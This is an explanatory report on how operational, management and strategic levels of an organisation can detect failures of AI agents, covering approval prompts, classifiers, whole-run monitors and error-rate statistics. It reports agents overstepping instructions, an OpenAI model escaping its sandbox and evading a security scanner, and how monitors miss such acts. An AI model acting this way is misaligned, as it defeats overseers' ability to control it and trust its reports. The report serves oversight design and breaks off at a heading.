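# Overseeing AI agents inside organisations: what the operational, management and strategic levels can each detect

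## AI agents, oversight and the three levels of an organisation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a purchasing system. Companies and public bodies now give agents work that employees used to do, such as ordering supplies, changing software, answering customers and moving data between internal systems. Often nobody approves the individual steps, but people still monitor the work in different amounts of detail. A buyer or an engineer may look at a single order or command, while a department head looks at monthly figures and a board of directors reads a short quarterly summary.

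When an AI agent fails, it matters who was in a position to notice. Working that out requires terms for what agents do, a definition of oversight, and an account of the information that people at each level of an organisation work with. Management scholars developed that account in the 1960s, when firms were starting to use computers for stock control and payroll.

### How an agent acts inside an organisation's systems

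Most current agents consist of a language model and a program around it. The program sends the model the goal, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as to run a command, send a message or place an order. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is done or a limit on time, steps or cost ends it. An action is one step that reads or changes something outside the agent. A run is the whole sequence of reasoning and actions by one agent on one task, and a fleet is all the agents an organisation has at work.

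An agent's actions are limited by its credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens by which a system recognises a caller and looks up what that caller may do. An agent may borrow the credentials of the employee it works for, or it may have an account of its own. The choice affects how easily anyone can later find out what happened. If an agent places an order through an employee's account, the purchasing system shows the employee's name against the order. If many agents share one account, the records do not show which of them placed it.

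An agent's run leaves traces in two places. The program around the model can keep a transcript of the model's written reasoning, each tool request and each result. The systems that the agent uses also keep logs. For example, the purchasing system stores the order and the mail server stores the message. The transcript gives the context of an action, and the receiving system's log confirms what went through. Different departments may hold the transcript and the logs, and then neither department has the full evidence.

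Agents can also start other agents. An agent with a large task may split it into parts and give each part to another agent with a written instruction. Each of these agents has its own run and transcript, and may get the first agent's credentials or a narrower set. The person who gave the original instruction has usually not read the later ones. To reconstruct who asked for what, an investigator has to join several transcripts, which is only possible if the software recorded the links between them.

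In an invented example, a company runs 200 purchasing agents. Each places 50 orders in an eight-hour working day, for a total of 10,000 orders a day. The purchasing system caps each order at 5,000 euros. At the operational level, buyers and checking software look at individual orders. At the management level, a head of purchasing answers for the process as a whole. At the strategic level, the executives and the board set the budget and the policy on suppliers.

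### Oversight as monitoring plus intervention

Laws and company policies use the term "human oversight" more often than they define it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. It describes oversight as a deliberate human activity, often spread over several people and departments, that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, an established criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough on its own.

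Their definition allows for technical tools that support oversight, and with AI agents these tools tend to do most of the monitoring. Software checks each order against a limit or scans each command for known dangers. People then decide what the software looks for and what happens when it finds something.

Oversight requires the power to intervene as well as to monitor. For Gaube and colleagues, an intervention can be correcting an output, halting a process, redesigning a system or escalating, which means passing a signal to a level with more authority or a wider view. Each requires an overseer who understands that action is needed and has the means to take it. They warn that making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent creates an illusion of control. Escalation is the weakest of these interventions for preventing harm, because it has no effect until the level that receives the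 signal acts on it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define "oversight" more narrowly, as review after the event together with policy and governance. They reserve "control" for operational and technical measures that prevent failures before or during deployment. A cap that blocks an order would then be control, and a monthly review of orders would be oversight. They concede that the classification depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. An automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end can be seen as a machine with an overseer, or as one system with a human part. The wider sense used by Gaube and colleagues is more convenient for comparing levels, because a cap and a review may be two chances to catch the same bad order, and they are harder to compare if the definition separates them.

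Manheim and Homewood also draw on Cullen and Brennan's work on company boards, which distinguished control, monitoring and oversight and showed that a board cannot accomplish all three. This distinction matters when a policy assigns "oversight of AI" to the directors without saying which of the three it means.

### Anthony's three levels and the information each one uses

The division into three levels comes from Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School. In *Framework for Analysis*, Anthony (1964) argued that firms made expensive errors by treating "planning and control" as a single activity, and he divided it into three. Strategic planning decides on changes in the organisation's objectives, the resources for reaching them and the policies that govern those resources. Management control takes the objectives more or less as given and makes sure that the organisation obtains and uses its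 resources effectively and efficiently. Technical control covers activities for which it is possible to calculate roughly the best relation between inputs and results. Anthony's *Planning and Control Systems* (1965) renamed this third activity operational control, the process of making sure that people carry out specific tasks effectively and efficiently. Strategic planning sets the guidelines for management control, which sets them for operational control.

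Anthony's main example of the lowest level resembles the work of the purchasing agents. If a firm can estimate the demand for an item, the cost of making and storing it and the loss from an unfilled order, it can use a formula to calculate how much stock to hold. The system can then issue a replenishment order from the formula alone. Anthony counted the work of the people who devised the formula as management control. He added that managers must watch for an unforeseen "foul-up" or a change in the conditions the technique depends on.

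Gorry and Morton (1971) adopted Anthony's categories in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* and asked what information each requires. The table combines the two accounts, with the entries on age taken from Anthony.

| Information | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Single events in exact quantities | Summaries of many events, in rounded figures | Aggregates and rough estimates |
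| Age | Real time | Often retrospective, on a fixed timetable | Mostly about the future; past figures as background |
| Scope | One narrow activity | All parts of a unit or of the whole organisation | Wide, with many types of information |
| Source | Largely internal | Mostly internal, some of it from conversation | In large part external |

Anthony thought these differences desirable. Computer specialists of his day dreamed of a display that would show managers the current state of every activity in the firm, and he advised against building it. He wrote that managers have no use for knowing when lot No. 1007 moved from station 27 to station 28. They need to know whether the process is going to plan and, if not, where the trouble lies. Their reports are mostly in money, the only common measure for labour, materials and products. A failure that costs nothing at first, such as an agent reading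 files it has no legitimate need for, does not appear in such a report.

According to Gorry and Morton, the levels differ in the kind of information they use, and only partly in how aggregated it is. Much of what strategists need was never in the operational records. Adding up every purchase order, for example, would not show that a supplier is in financial trouble or that a regulator is preparing a new rule. Summarising agents' logs further would give directors a tidier picture of the firm's operations but no information about events outside it.

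The empirical support for this scheme is modest. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, found firm support for the claim that the attributes of information vary between levels in the predicted direction, although how well the students could tell those attributes apart depended partly on how the material was presented. Augustine and Clark (1990), in *The Use of System Dynamics to Measure the Value of Information*, built a computer model of a manufacturer, fitted it to the American can industry and made the information at each level worse in turn, over 37 simulations of 200 weeks each. Poorer information did the most damage at the operational level. Delaying strategic information by up to 13 weeks did the least damage of any change they tried, which fits the habit of quarterly reporting. But an average can maker's position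 changes slowly, so this result is weak evidence about a firm whose agents place thousands of orders in a morning.

### Where the levels shade into one another

Anthony held that the processes differ enough to need different systems, but that "one shades into another", and he called his classification tentative. Gorry and Morton repeat this caution. The levels also primarily describe kinds of activity rather than groups of people, so one person can work at all three. A head of purchasing, for example, might check a disputed invoice, review the month's spending and advise the executives on supplier policy on the same day.

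With that reservation, this report defines the three levels as follows for organisations that use agents. The operational level consists of the people and software that watch single actions and runs, over seconds to hours. The management level consists of the people responsible for a group of agents or a process, who see patterns across runs over hours to weeks. The strategic level consists of executives and the board, who set aims and limits and see summaries over weeks to years. The time spans are rough, and Anthony did not give any.

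Agents blur the boundary between the operational and management levels in a way he did not foresee. He assigned computers to the operational level because the rules there are explicit enough to program, and he rejected the prediction that computers would make middle managers obsolete, since no program could replace their judgement. Gorry and Morton already saw this boundary moving. Reordering stock had once been the skilled decision of a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better for standard items, and the firm could read that formula. An agent that weighs two suppliers against each other, or words a reply to an angry customer, does work for which no formula exists, and does it at the level and pace of operational control. The people who oversee it therefore lose the calculated standard that made control at that level comparatively easy.

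The upper boundary fails for a different reason. In Anthony's scheme, a strategic change starts with a strategic decision, which a small number of senior people take, sometimes in secret. A fleet of agents may cause a strategic change without any such decision. A strategic effect is a change in the organisation's aims, total exposure, legal position or future options that operational staff cannot undo, regardless of who caused it. A purchasing agent may produce one in seconds with a single routine action, such as accepting a contract term that binds the company for years.

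### Three schemes that resemble the levels

Internal auditors speak of "three lines" (formerly "three lines of defence"). The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and own its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which reports independently to the governing body. The lines differ in how independent they are of the work, not in how far they are from the single action, which is what separates Anthony's levels. The buyer and the head of purchasing are both in the first line although they work at different levels, and an internal auditor can examine a single order as easily as the policy behind all of them.

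With a "human in the loop", an agent's action waits for a person's approval, while with a "human on the loop" it goes ahead unless the person stops it. Both terms mostly concern single actions, so they describe oversight at the operational level and don't cover the management or strategic levels. Neither arrangement guarantees much by itself. Manheim and Homewood point out that some systems include a person only as a formality, with no provision for that person's judgement to change anything.

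The most similar framework is from Gaube and colleagues, who propose layers of oversight. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before harm occurs. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign, as when a developer notices that a model's accuracy is slipping. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use reports from patients to order that the model be retrained.

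Real-time oversight matches the operational level well, and systemic oversight covers the same time span as the management level, though its typical member is a developer, not a line manager. The third layer does not match the strategic level, because a compliance officer checks whether the use of a system obeys the rules. Executives and directors decide whether the organisation should depend on the system at all and how much loss from it the organisation can bear, and none of the three layers has these decisions as its main task. However, Gaube and colleagues place their layers inside a larger structure that runs from staff and management to regulators and government. They also stress that the layers consist of roles, so one person can fill several.

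### Four conditions for detecting a failure

Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. Whether a given level has that ability depends on four conditions. All four follow from Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight and their requirements for successful monitoring, though they do not list the conditions in this form.

A level of the organisation can detect a problem only if the evidence reaches it. A log may contain the decisive line, but that does not help people who cannot open the log or who receive only a summary total. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered over several systems. The signs are scattered in this way when one department holds an agent's transcript and another holds the order records.

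A level can detect a failure only if it reviews the agent's actions over a long enough period. Checking actions one at a time can catch failures that consist of a single action. Other failures exist only as a pattern across many actions, such as a slow drift towards one supplier, and even a careful reviewer will miss the drift if they look at each order for ten seconds and then forget it. Reviewing a longer period can reveal the pattern, but perhaps only after the harm has occurred.

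The level also needs a standard to compare with. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing a system against a benchmark, which may be a performance threshold, a legal rule or a professional norm. Checking against the cap of 5,000 euros is trivial, but before anyone can check whether an agent chose a sensible supplier, somebody must define "sensible". In *Management Control Systems*, Lorange and Scott Morton (1974) describe how firms use plans and budgets as standards and diagnose deviations afterwards. They add that a variable a firm cannot measure adequately cannot become a robust part of its control system. This claim is hard to dispute, although they present their paper as a set of hypotheses from experience in the field.

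Finally, someone must have the job of looking. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight "does not arise incidentally"; an organisation has to name people, train them and give them time. Naming too many people can also fail. When the group tried its framework on a hiring process, it found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the matter to the other. *The Information Needs of Business with Special Application to Managerial Decision Making* (Gray, 1980) repeats a "perhaps apocryphal" story in which a company president put a 100-dollar bill in the middle of each of his 13 vice presidents' daily printouts, and only one of the bills had turned up by evening.

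A level that lacks any of the four will detect the failure only by luck, and even a level with all four may miss it, because people tire of watching uneventful screens and sometimes misread what they see.

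## What the operational level can detect: single actions and single runs

The operational level has the most detailed evidence in the organisation. Its staff and software can inspect each command, order or message an agent issues, often before it takes effect, so they have the best chance of preventing harm. But they have little information beyond the current run, and agents usually take far too many actions for people to read them all.

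### What a run leaves for a reviewer to read

The most precise evidence is the tool call, which is the agent's request to use a tool. For a purchase, it contains the supplier, quantity and price, and for a command, it contains the full text. A reviewer can read the tool call before the program carries it out, but the consequences are harder to judge. For example, the reviewer may not know whether a command to delete a folder would remove temporary files, which is harmless, or customer records, which would be ruinous.

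System logs become available after an action has taken effect, and they usually don't include the instruction that led to it. A log entry for 400 chairs looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that the employee asked for 40.

Some software also pauses the agent and sends a person a permission request. A series of refusals is a warning, because it suggests that the agent keeps trying something it should not do. Security alerts come from software that guards the organisation's network and accounts, such as a scanner that looks for passwords in outgoing data. Reviewers can also read the agent's written reasoning, the text in which the model works out its next step. This may be the only evidence of why an agent did something, but it is also the evidence they have most reason to doubt.

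Published descriptions of agent systems cover monitoring much more clearly than intervention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly engineering, security and governance texts. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, the point at which a person or a rule could stop the agent in 6, and a way to recover from a wrong action in 2. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so these counts are weak evidence of how common the controls are. They do suggest that a buyer who reads a vendor's documentation will learn more about what is logged than about how the agent can be stopped.

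### Human approval, automatic review and review of the whole run

In the oldest arrangement, a person approves each action. That person may know things that no system has recorded, for instance that a customer moved last week or that a warehouse is about to close. But according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an effective approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task, foresee unintended results, follow the agent's plan over many steps and remember what it has already done. Current interfaces give little help with any of this.

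An automatic reviewer reads each action in place of the person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, software decides whether to allow the agent's actions. Fixed rules first let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the changes. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement with a bias towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The agent receives the reason for any refusal and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to a person.

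This design suits actions that are dangerous in themselves or that go beyond the instruction. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code archive, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode would block both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for the action.

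Review of the whole run covers the same tool calls in order, so it can detect steps that are each permissible but harmful together. For example, an agent may be free to read salary data and to email a supplier, but no one would want it to do one after the other. A monitor that can pause the run may still come too late to stop the first step. In practice the two kinds of automatic review overlap. Anthropic's classifier decides on one action at a time, but its input includes the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls.

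| Failure | Person approves each action | Software reviews each action | Software reviews the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden command | Yes, if attentive | Yes, if a rule covers it | Yes, but perhaps after the event |
| Destructive change | Yes, if the effect is clear from the request | Often; errs where consent is ambiguous | Often; may come too late |
| Wrong recipient | Yes, if the person knows the right one | Only if the instruction or a list of trusted recipients reveals the mismatch | Somewhat better, since earlier steps may show where the address came from |
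| Steps that are harmful only together | Rarely | Rarely, unless earlier steps are in view | Yes; this is its purpose |
| Task that was wrong from the start | Sometimes, from outside knowledge | No | Rarely |

The last row describes a limit of the whole operational level. An automatic reviewer judges an agent's actions against its instructions, so it will not flag an agent that perfectly executes a bad instruction. The problem is worse when agents instruct other agents. Anthropic notes that a subordinate agent's task always looks fully authorised from within that agent's run, because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request. Anthropic's software therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while the original request is still available for comparison.

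### A shop that lost money one sale at a time

A well-documented commercial failure shows how these limits combine. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office, where it had to choose stock, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent began well, finding suppliers for speciality drinks employees wanted, but had lost money by the end of the month. It had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them, without recognising that they were exploiting it.

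Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the failures of the first trial did not consist of a single wrong output. This is true of the discounts. Shops often give discounts and the agent had the authority to do so, so a reviewer who approved each one separately would have had no strong reason to refuse. Only the series showed that customers had learned to ask. But several other losses were single actions that a simple check could have stopped. The purchase price of a metal cube was known, and a rule against selling below it would have blocked every sale of a cube at a loss. The same rule would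 have prevented the loss of the console. In terms of the four conditions for detection, the operation had the evidence but lacked a standard to compare it with.

The sums were trivial and the shop was an experiment. In a firm with ordinary accounts, the loss would have appeared in the monthly figures, well after the operational level could have prevented it.

### Why most alarms are false

Exact checks, such as a minimum price, rarely raise false alarms, but most checks on agents involve judgement and raise them more often. When harmful actions are rare, even a good reviewer making these judgements will raise far more false alarms than true ones.

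The company with 200 purchasing agents places 10,000 orders a day. Suppose that 1 order in 10,000 is harmful, and that an automatic reviewer flags 90% of harmful orders and 1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags, on average, 0.9 harmful orders and about 100 harmless ones, or about 101 in total. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 0.9 divided by 100.9, or about 0.9%. A buyer would have to investigate about 112 flags on average to find one harmful order. At five minutes per flag, a day's flags would take more than eight hours.

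In general, let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), *s* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. Then:

precision = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If harmful actions are rare and most flags are false, precision is roughly *p* × *s* / *f*. Catching more of the harmful orders barely raises precision, because *s* is already 0.9 and cannot exceed 1. Reducing false alarms helps a lot, and so does raising the base rate, which the company can do by reviewing only the orders most likely to be harmful. The table shows the effect of each change on its own. Its last row assumes that the riskiest 5% of orders, such as those to new suppliers, contain 80% of the harmful ones.

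| Reviewer | Flags per day | Precision | Harmful orders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 101 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Flags every harmful order | 101 | 1.0% | 100% |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless orders instead of 1% | 11 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Reviews only the riskiest 5% of orders | 6 | 12.6% | 72% |

The improvement in the last row has a price: a fifth of the harmful orders now go through without any review.

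A second look at each flag has a similar effect. Anthropic tested a two-stage check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process flagged 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, if 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 flag in 900 would be right after the first stage and about 1 in 50 after both.

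How much low precision matters depends on who handles the false alarms. In auto mode, the agent usually does, by trying another way after a refusal, and no one loses any time. A purchasing system could likewise hold a flagged order and query the supplier automatically before involving a buyer. Low precision becomes a serious problem when every flag goes to a person, who may stop paying attention after a hundred false alarms for each real one.

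### How well people review what agents do

Many organisations still depend on a person to check what their agents do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

Much of the recent data on how people review agents' actions comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and infers that many click without reading. The approval rate alone cannot establish this. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to show them a harmful request.

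In a test arranged by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

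The automatic reviewer blocked 937 commands, 800 of which the testers approved. The testers refused 6 that it would have allowed. If the company had used both and the testers had behaved in the same way, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands. About 1 in 10 commands would have passed both.

There are reasons to be cautious about the human figure. The testers worked in an artificial environment, on code that was not theirs, and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. An engineer working on her own company's database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results to justify changing a default setting. The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review beats constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone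 ahead and asks for independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims. A less favourable outside result is available only in a second-hand summary. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. That is far above Anthropic's 17%, but a higher miss rate on ambiguous requests is consistent with the company's finding that the classifier errs most where consent is unclear.

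Data from real use agrees with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work, and a language model graded the harm.

The decline over a session resembles what psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines this as a person becoming less likely to identify rare but relevant events the longer they monitor a continuous stream. Railways have dealt with the problem for decades. They installed pedals and buttons that drivers had to press at intervals to prove they were awake, but early studies found that drivers learned to respond automatically even when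 they had lost awareness of the situation. Clicking "approve" is an equally simple movement, so it is similarly weak evidence that a reviewer is paying attention.

People miss faults even when they have plenty of time to look, so tiredness is not the whole explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions were correct, some contained a defect that visibly failed a check, and some contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible defects but often missed the silent ones, and they remained highly confident after running general checks that could not have exposed the fault. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they noticed their own inattention only after an output had plainly gone wrong.

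Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When people reviewed the usual long list of steps and summaries, they overlooked small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. This is awkward for an organisation because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask for help.

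All of this evidence comes from programming or short computer tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field's controlled studies for mostly using artificial verification tasks and proxy measures, and much of the remaining literature for being conceptual. Little is known about how well a buyer reviews an agent's orders over a working year.

### Whether fewer checkpoints restore attention

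One response to these findings is to give up on human approval as a safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than reviewers can follow. Reviewers trust the output too much, approve it by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge it. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

The opposing view is that organisations have been asking people to approve the wrong things, and that people approve out of habit because nearly every request is routine. Shi and DiFranzo argue that human attention should go to actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that are highly uncertain, or that affect people other than the user. Approval must also come before the action takes effect, since consent is useless once a payment has gone out.

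*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a guard that scores 125 actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best policy sends 72% of the actions to the reviewer, and 22% of the dangerous ones get through. If the guard sends everything, 39% get through. In the simulation, more human review makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. Turan notes that this result follows directly from the assumption about reviewer fatigue and that no human subjects took part.

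Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse but contradicts the one that they start out perfect. Its testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen few requests. If that figure were typical, cutting the number of requests would raise a reviewer's detection rate from 5% to a still poor 17%.

The best evidence for the risk-based approach concerns plans. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, users could add steps to an agent's plan or split a step in two before the agent turned each main step into an action. A person who edits a plan has to consider the task as a whole, and may notice that it was wrong from the start. But a rejection shows only that the user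 wanted something else, not that they would have spotted a dangerous step. Nobody appears to have repeated the swapped-command test on plans.

Experienced users seem to have moved towards selective supervision on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work between one user message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But in another 17% of cases the agent was slow,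 stuck or doing too much, which had little to do with oversight. Users who no longer approve actions in advance also have to interrupt to stop one, so the rate might rise even if attention did not.

Selective approval also depends on identifying the risky actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person could manage to approve that share of actions, but it may be higher outside software work, which made up almost half of the sample and where earlier versions are easy to restore. Nearly all of a purchasing agent's orders are commitments to an outside party, so its risky actions would need another definition, such as using a new supplier or signing a contract longer than a year. People may also disagree on the definition. When Turan asked a language model to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic reviewer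 labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one labelled only 45 safe.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people should do more of the work of oversight before the agent starts. They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing aggregate patterns is too coarse for harms that become recognisable only afterwards. Under their proposal, the responsible person would set rules, values and escalation conditions in advance and revise them after each inspection. The argument is philosophical and is not backed by a trial. The proposal's practical strength is that people can write escalation conditions when they are not tired from reviewing dozens of requests.

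Overall, the evidence favours fewer, better-chosen approval requests over requiring approval for everything, mainly because the latter performs so badly. It gives little reason to expect that reviewers will examine the remaining requests carefully unless the organisation also tests whether they do, for instance by inserting harmless fakes, as Anthropic's vendor did.

### Why OpenAI began to monitor whole runs

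Approvals and action-by-action checks both rest on the assumption that a harmful action looks harmful when it occurs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company no longer relies on that assumption for its longest-running models. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and reported back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

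In one test the model was told to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. After about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but early detection could not make the result private again, because other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later record entries cite it.

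A second episode is a better argument for reviewing sequences of actions. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then changed the form of its later steps so that the scanner no longer detected one. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something that no one would have approved. The GitHub episode doesn't really show this, because publishing outside Slack broke an explicit instruction and a check on that single action could in principle have caught it.

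OpenAI paused internal access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

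To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. The company itself judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, but one was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on the machine. It did no damage only because it happened to time out. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

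The new monitor still has the base-rate problem, because a person has to examine each paused run. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has been adjusting it to interrupt less often, but does not report how many of the pauses were false alarms. Most agents also have less need for such a monitor. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, although the longest 0.1% had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Organisations that give agents work lasting hours or days have a stronger reason to review whole runs.

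### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

OpenAI had unusually clear evidence of intent in the scanner episode because the model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was trying to get round the scanner. Without those statements, an investigator would have had to infer the purpose from a series of odd technical steps. Written reasoning can also give early warning, since the model may describe a plan before carrying out any of it.

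Anthropic nevertheless withholds the agent's reasoning from the classifier in auto mode. An agent can produce persuasive justifications, for example that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, and a classifier that reads them may accept them. When the company tried including the agent's messages and the results of its tools, the classifier did worse on the test cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic thinks the shorter transcript is easier to judge and makes the agent's account less likely to influence the decision.

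The two companies' choices are compatible. Monitoring actions may expose a bad intention that an agent keeps out of its reasoning, and monitoring reasoning may expose one when the agent's actions look harmless. Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

AI researchers worry that written reasoning will become less dependable as evidence. A model can do part of its work without writing it down, so the text may leave out what determined the action. Training may also reward reasoning that looks acceptable to its readers, which could teach a model to produce acceptable text whether or not it behaves acceptably. If an agent writes that it intends to break a rule, that is a good reason to stop the run and investigate. But the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so the reviewer still has to compare the reasoning with the tool calls and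 the logs of the systems the agent used.

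## What the management level can detect: patterns across runs and agents

A head of purchasing rarely reads tool calls or transcripts, but can compare thousands of orders by agent, supplier and week. Some failures show only in these comparisons, such as a slowly rising error rate or a fault shared by many agents. Agents may also spoil one another's work, accumulate permissions they no longer need, or run without being registered.

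### A small rise in the error rate

Suppose that 1.0% of the purchasing agents' orders cost more than they should, and that the share rises to 1.2%. One agent places 250 orders in a five-day week, so its expected number of overpriced orders goes from 2.5 to 3. Nobody could notice that rise, because the weekly count varies by chance with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 1.6. A week with five overpriced orders is unremarkable at either rate. The whole fleet places 50,000 orders in the same week, so its expected count goes from 500 to 600. That rise is four and a half times the fleet's standard deviation of about 22, and chance alone would almost never produce it.

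In general, if the error rate goes from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and a manager pools *n* independent orders, the size of the rise in standard deviations is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × √*n* / √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀))

The signal grows with the square root of the number of orders. A single agent would need 1,000 working days, about four years, to supply as much evidence as the fleet does in a week.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently, which is optimistic for agents because one wrong entry in a price list may make ten orders too expensive. If all the errors came in groups of ten, the standard deviation of the weekly count would be about 71, and a rise of 100 would no longer stand out. Estimating the normal variation from past weeks is therefore safer than using the formula. The company also has to find out which orders were overpriced. If it does so only through a monthly comparison with market prices,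 pooling the orders does not help until the end of the month.

### The cumulative-sum test

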